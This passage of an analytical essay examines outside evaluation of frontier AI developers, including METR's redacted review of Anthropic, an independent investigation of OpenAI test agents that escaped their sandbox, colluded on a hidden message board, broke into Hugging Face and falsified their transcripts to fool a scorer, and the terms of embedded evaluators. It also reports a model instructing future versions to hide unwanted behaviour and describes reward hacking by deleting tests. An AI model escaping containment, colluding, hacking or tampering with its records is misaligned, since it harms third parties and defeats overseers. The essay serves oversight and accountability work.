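That is just below the threshold, but the same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top, so the estimates do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

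Outsiders can't easily resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. In a statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, particularly because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

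Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

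McCandlish's argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could be dangerous. But it doesn't justify making METR the only outsider to see the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could say whether it reached the same estimate without publishing the details.

### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and can test only the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on the number of requests may prevent a large enough test, and that harm may already have occurred by the time anyone finds a problem.

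Independent researchers also face legal and practical risks. Testing whether a model will help with a crime requires asking it to, which companies' terms of service often forbid. Automated systems that detect misuse may be unable to tell researchers from criminals and may close the researchers' accounts too.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people for doing good-faith safety research in the public interest, or suspend their accounts for it. They called these protections a legal and a technical safe harbour. Some companies already ran special access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these an inadequate substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

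One objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. A company could reduce this problem by asking a university or another trusted body to vouch for researchers in advance, or by letting people appeal against a suspension. Neither measure would help much with an unreleased model, because a safe harbour protects people who test what they can already access and does not require a company to give them more access.

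### Security and the limits on access

Developers have good reasons to limit what they share. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model without safety training could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and that details of a company's filters would help attackers avoid them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally pass knowledge from one to another.

Even a list of word probabilities can reveal trade secrets. At its last step, a typical language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the internal list has 5,000 numbers, the scores can vary in at most 5,000 independent ways, even with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count these ways to find the length of the internal list, which the developer may have kept secret.

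Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed on 31 August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and had later systematically probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious, because the thief could have used the model until somebody noticed.

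However, a key like that lets a thief use a model but not copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can provide deeper access in the same way, by letting an evaluator request internal values or fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive material, the evaluator can work at the developer's offices. Companies can also issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and record which files people open. Other industries already use such measures for inspections and audits.

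Secure enclaves, a form of the protected hardware used for private AI services, need further development because all parties still have to be online at the same time. Setting up any of these measures takes time from staff who may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

These measures work well against leaks and misuse by an evaluator, but they don't address the redactions in METR's November report, because Anthropic had already trusted METR with the evidence and was worried about what others would do with it.

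## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI found evidence four days later that its own agents were responsible.

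METR's agreements with developers had mostly dealt with possible future harm, but this investigation concerned a break-in that had already happened. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR study the records, along with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

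### The questions and the dates

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
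7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones in a proposal that METR published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question is fair, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer because a yes would put part of the blame on a benchmark.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory, a store of software packages that its agents shared, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The agreement did not allow the investigators to check whether an agent had gained such control earlier. Nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later.

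The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

### Two days that became six

OpenAI planned one two-day visit, but the investigators worked at its offices for six days over three visits because they kept finding that they lacked important records. The most useful of these were transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. The missing records also included the messages that the agents had left for one another in Artifactory, which the investigators call a message board.

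| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries; the full 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries |

OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the first visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete this selection was. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data, but offered to proceed without it if their report could state the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect everything.

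During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back.

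For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. They repeated their test on 100 new messages, found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and identified a likely agent for another six. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board.

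That is slightly more than the sample can prove by itself. The lowest true share p that fits 99 successes out of 100, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 95%

Many transcripts had short gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board, up from 30%.

The extra visits also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, so a report based on the original two days would have omitted this.

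### Access to staff, models and training

The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, about eight of them during the first visit. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data and rely on staff to extract it.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI called this model "highly persistent" and did not intend to release it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so, and they used it to analyse the records.

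METR lists no training code or training data among the materials it received. How training had produced the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope, and OpenAI redacted some of what the investigators had learned about the internal model's training.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

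The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of the first messages, they had a method for generating the answer to any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, which made it natural to assume that the agents were looking for the answers.

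The agents were apparently mistaken. The investigators understood that OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the generated answer. Reading the evaluation code could have settled this.

The agents' motives appear to have been mixed. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer, but 89 had also wanted solutions or other agents' records. The analysis classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

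The investigators also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

On the seventh question, the investigators concluded that ExploitGym had contributed. Its creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test could not be broken into in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

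### What this added to OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period and addresses questions the investigators could not examine, such as why the company's safeguards failed. However, Forlini notes that it includes neither the agents' actual messages nor the prompt OpenAI gave them.

The investigators filled part of this gap by publishing many messages and passages of reasoning. They also described the instructions, which required each agent to use one specified vulnerability and included a warning that it would fail if it used another approach. They reconstructed how the agents organised themselves, and found that one agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active.

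The two reports agree on a good deal, but neither fully confirms the other. OpenAI says the investigators' work informed its analysis, and the investigators took some technical details of the break-in from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Records that the agents had falsified

An agent acts by issuing commands and reading the results, and its transcript should record both accurately. Some agents found ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, in an attempt to fool the scorer they expected. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

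The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the AI search that produced this count missed some cases, including one involving the agent that started the message board.

All the falsified entries they found were small and obvious experiments. They used several checks to look for anything worse:

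- They had an AI model search every transcript for tampering, then followed up the results.
- They matched messages on the board to the actions that had produced them, which compared two separate records of the same events.
- They searched for attempts to edit or delete messages and old transcript entries. They found many attempts but no successes.
- They rebuilt the timing of the agents' actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 of them. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

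OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

The investigators argue that agents capable of a large, undetectable deception would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. That seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that good enough tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators had two advantages that they couldn't count on in a future incident. The agents had to set up each trick with commands that appeared in the record, and they made no apparent effort to disguise their chains of thought, where they discussed the tampering openly.

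The agents could have changed old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied its records on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the machines that stored those records. The investigators thought this tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but the investigators had no transcripts from those last days.

Better storage would solve only part of the problem. Agents often edited the logs on their own test machines, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The falsified results were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them, because the agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands. A tamper-proof log, like the ones Apple and Google use for their server software, would have preserved the false results.

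### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose that they averaged only one million, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need:

1,300 × 1,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 3.9 million minutes, or 65,000 hours

That is more than 30 years of full-time work, and the investigators had six days. They handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment for the investigation. The agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read some passages themselves, mostly ones the agents had picked.

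The AI agents made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

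The more serious worry is that Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had lied and were not confident they would have noticed. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send the transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

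Some of the findings depend on Sol's judgement much more than others. The investigators counted messages by matching patterns in the text, and the figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that OpenAI's simple search produced. The figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the weakest because it relies on Sol to recognise deception, and Sol had failed to describe deception clearly in a case the investigators checked.

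### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, "except where explicitly noted".

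The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures such as the agents' computing budgets and details of how their test machines reset. The investigators accepted that these cuts protected intellectual property. Readers can see where most of the cuts are, but have to trust the investigators about their importance.

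OpenAI commented on more than confidential information, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims.

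This unusually candid admission makes the report easier to interpret. The numbers and quotations deserve more trust than the choice of emphasis. But outsiders can't tell which decisions the pressure affected, because the drafts are private. Reuters later reported that control over publication was also in dispute when OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated terms with embedded evaluators.

### Were the terms too narrow?

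Critics objected that three people with six days on site could not properly investigate an incident of this size, and that OpenAI had kept them from examining some of the most important questions. The limits on dates are the easiest part of this criticism to check. OpenAI staff had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators saw one transcript from 26 June, the first day in scope. It showed an agent discovering a message board that other agents were already using, so the behaviour had begun before the period the investigators were allowed to examine.

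One of the topics excluded from the investigation was why nobody had stopped the agents sooner, potentially the most embarrassing question for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own account, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the investigators had no mandate to check whether the list of warning signs was complete.

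Some critics also objected to OpenAI calling the work independent in its announcement, because the company controlled the access and could redact the report. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that outside evaluators generally have privileged access and know, whether or not anyone says so, "that it comes at a cost".

The investigators defended the access they received. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions, and gave them more than a thousand transcripts with raw chains of thought. It raised their limit on model use from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million so they could analyse the data quickly. It also invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

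Both sides have a good case, because they are mostly judging different things. OpenAI was generous with evidence about the seven questions it had accepted, especially by the third visit, but the critics are right that it had accepted too few. Investigators can't use transcripts about one week in July to explain what happened in May, however many they get.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR had urged AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need much more access than OpenAI gave.

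| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
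| For a deeper study, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal also included three questions that the agreement with OpenAI left out: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had led to the behaviour. METR had allowed for narrower early investigations to give the public basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI fits that description well, but it can't replace the full investigation.

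The question about training matters most for preventing another incident. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they joined in so readily. According to OpenAI's report, which Forlini quotes, unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". Both clues are plausible, but they come from OpenAI itself.

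An outsider with the training code, data and checkpoints could find out when the agents started to contact one another and whether OpenAI had rewarded them for results they achieved that way. OpenAI says it encrypted the internal model rather than deleting it, so it could presumably still let investigators run the model in a properly isolated environment.

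## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and had to ask its staff for every set of records. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems for an agreed period and could, in principle, look for such evidence directly. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow embedded evaluators.

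Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Sam Altman also pledged "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's evaluators would similarly be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

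Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI followed on 16 November. Anthropic gave one evaluator roughly what Amodei had promised, while OpenAI signed agreements with four on much narrower terms. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to study the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

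CNA reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter as much as the hardware, since an employee may mention a problem that the evaluators would not have thought to look for.

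Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

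The agreement makes exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but news reports differ on what the exceptions mean. CNA says all three are off limits to METR. An earlier CNA story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News both describe them as grounds for redaction. If that is right, METR's staff could study the architecture and use what they learned, as long as they didn't publish the details.

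METR is the only evaluator in the third and highest tier. Evaluators in the second tier get less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also reviewed the gpt-oss tests, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

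This makes SecureBio's review partly a trial period. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Caution with new evaluators is reasonable when secrets are involved, but Anthropic also decides which ones move past this stage, which gives those hoping to do so a reason to be gentle.

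The other partnerships were at an early stage in October. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Both involve daily contact with staff and systems, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

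### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Access is "based on what each evaluation needs", so an assessor may not get everything on the list.

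**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with nine for the ExecuTorch audit.

The team will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It will assess four claims:

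- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these methods.
- Strong tests do not get them to do so.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian-language report, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

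For the first stage, OpenAI promises Apollo selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of how staff intervened in training. The terms thezvi quotes also let Apollo see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

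OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to report something awkward may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Another rule bars Apollo from publishing information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish the finding. If it can't find the logs and OpenAI won't attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's account. The rule stops Apollo from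 publishing one person's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report when Apollo can't get other evidence.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

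METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can query relevant checkpoints and read monitoring records and rollouts (records of the model's attempts at tasks). METR sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access.

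OpenAI had also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two sides had not settled the scope. On 22 October, METR reported on a similar earlier exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

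**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It will consider how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Its staff will have access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can also run some of their own tests.

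Transluce's announcement describes its terms in more detail than the others do. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which is outside OpenAI's management, will also receive the unredacted report and see the evidence even if the public can't.

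The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one such model. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who found a serious weakness in OpenAI's tests of such a model could tell the company and the committee but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

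**Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will use its own software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models, including during training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly meant to give outsiders a check on the company.

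| Evaluator | Length | Models and checkpoints | Source code | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date reported | Much as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Much as for the risk assessors, with an exception for architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
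| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | None reported | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Under discussion in October | More limited than METR's | None reported | Not reported | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and training checkpoints | Reportedly part of it | Employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions; OpenAI must attest to what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
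| METR at OpenAI | No length reported | Checkpoints from one training run | None named | None named | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one internal-only | Selected alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI makes available | One report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No length reported | Internals of models, including during training | None named | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, as the work progresses |

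OpenAI's critics focused on how these terms differed from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

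Ahmad's description may be accurate for the questions OpenAI has agreed to. But unlike employees, these evaluators mostly can't follow a problem from one project to another. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

### Which code the evaluators can read

Rollouts and checkpoints can show that a model behaves badly, and sometimes when the behaviour started. An evaluator often also needs the code to learn why training produced it.

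Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs. The code gives a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests after the repair and 0 if it doesn't. In one rollout, the model deletes a failing test and gets the reward. An evaluator who reads only the rollout will see one case of cheating. If the evaluator can also read the reward code, they will see that it never checks whether the tests are still there, so it would reward the same trick on every task, and they can tell the developer which line to change.

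Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR gets the run's rollouts and checkpoints, but the published description of its access doesn't mention the reward code. METR could therefore find the deleted test and might guess the cause from many similar cases, but it might need OpenAI to confirm the cause.

Apollo may be better placed. The Geek reports that Apollo will get part of the source code. Which part matters a lot, because Apollo's first claim is about training incentives. The reward code would be direct evidence about them, while the code that stores checkpoints would be almost useless.

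Transluce can review alignment tests that OpenAI selected, presumably including the code that runs and scores them. It could discover, for example, that a test for deception counts an evasive answer as honest, but it couldn't tell how many of the other tests have the same fault.

At Anthropic, METR can presumably read whatever code the company's risk assessors can. But if architecture is off limits, Anthropic can't show METR all its training code, because that code has to specify the model's architecture. METR could still read the parts that calculate rewards, filter data or monitor the model, if Anthropic stores them separately.

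Excluding the architecture would also make it harder to check a company's figures for computing power. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts only those. Someone who doesn't know the number of weights can't use it. METR could instead make an estimate from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but comparing the two methods would be a better check than either alone. Interpretability research would suffer more, since a researcher can hardly study a network's internal calculations without learning something about how its layers fit together.

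The other two exclusions are customer data and legally privileged material. Without customer data, METR can't check directly whether Claude behaves with real customers as it does in tests, or how much misuse Anthropic's filters miss. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold this data, but Anthropic could make up for some of the loss by supplying totals or conversations from volunteers. Legally privileged material is mostly communications with lawyers, and companies have good reason to withhold it because showing it to an outsider can end the privilege. But lawyers are often involved after a serious incident, so some of the most useful records of the incident might be privileged.

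### Comparing the terms with METR's request

In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR said in October that for its own experiments on unreleased models, it would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. With both, an evaluator could recreate the situation in which a model misbehaved and change one thing at a time to see what made the difference.

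Anthropic's third tier comes close to this request. It compares METR's access with that of employees doing the same kind of work. This is more useful than a comparison with employees in general, many of whom presumably can't read the training code either. The clearest shortfall is the exception for architecture.

OpenAI's agreement with METR is much further from the request. The company acknowledged part of the gap in a footnote to its announcement, which says the scope is "less expansive" than in METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. One training run is still worth studying, especially the largest. But if METR finds nothing alarming in it, readers will learn little about OpenAI's other models.

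The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Both companies accepted a good deal of openness about limits. But OpenAI's rules for Apollo are hard to reconcile with private interviews, because the company must know about conversations with any employee it hasn't already approved.

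*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Brundage and colleagues that defines an audit much more broadly than a code review, also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how rigorous an audit is. Auditors have to take less on trust at each higher level. AAL-1, the lowest, is an audit of a system within a fixed period, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

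By this measure, the assessments by Apollo and Transluce rank near the bottom, because they last for a fixed period and depend on OpenAI to select much of the evidence. METR's assessment of one training run also relied on OpenAI's selection, since OpenAI chose the run. METR's work at Anthropic probably ranks higher, because its staff can search internal systems and learn from employees things that the company did not choose to present.

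None of the arrangements comes close to AAL-4. A company that set out to deceive its evaluators could run a project on systems they didn't know about, or tell a few employees to keep quiet. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice than someone with ten days of API access, but they can't reliably prove that they have seen everything. There is no sign that either company is doing this, but the higher levels are meant to ensure that outsiders don't have to rely on the company's honesty.

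### The dispute over publication

Both companies had considered stricter terms. As recently as 5 October, they wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

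Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The final terms are mostly consistent with these replies, but they also fit the anonymous account. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October, and Anthropic still requires approval for evaluators in its first tier. The terms therefore can't show who was right about the earlier negotiations. However, a contract seen by Reuters shows that the companies already used language that could stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent.

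The right to redact can work much like a right to edit. If an evaluator concludes that a safeguard is weak and the company removes every example, readers can't judge the conclusion. METR's right to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions helps, because it makes an unreasonable removal embarrassing. Apollo and Transluce have a weaker form of this protection. They can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

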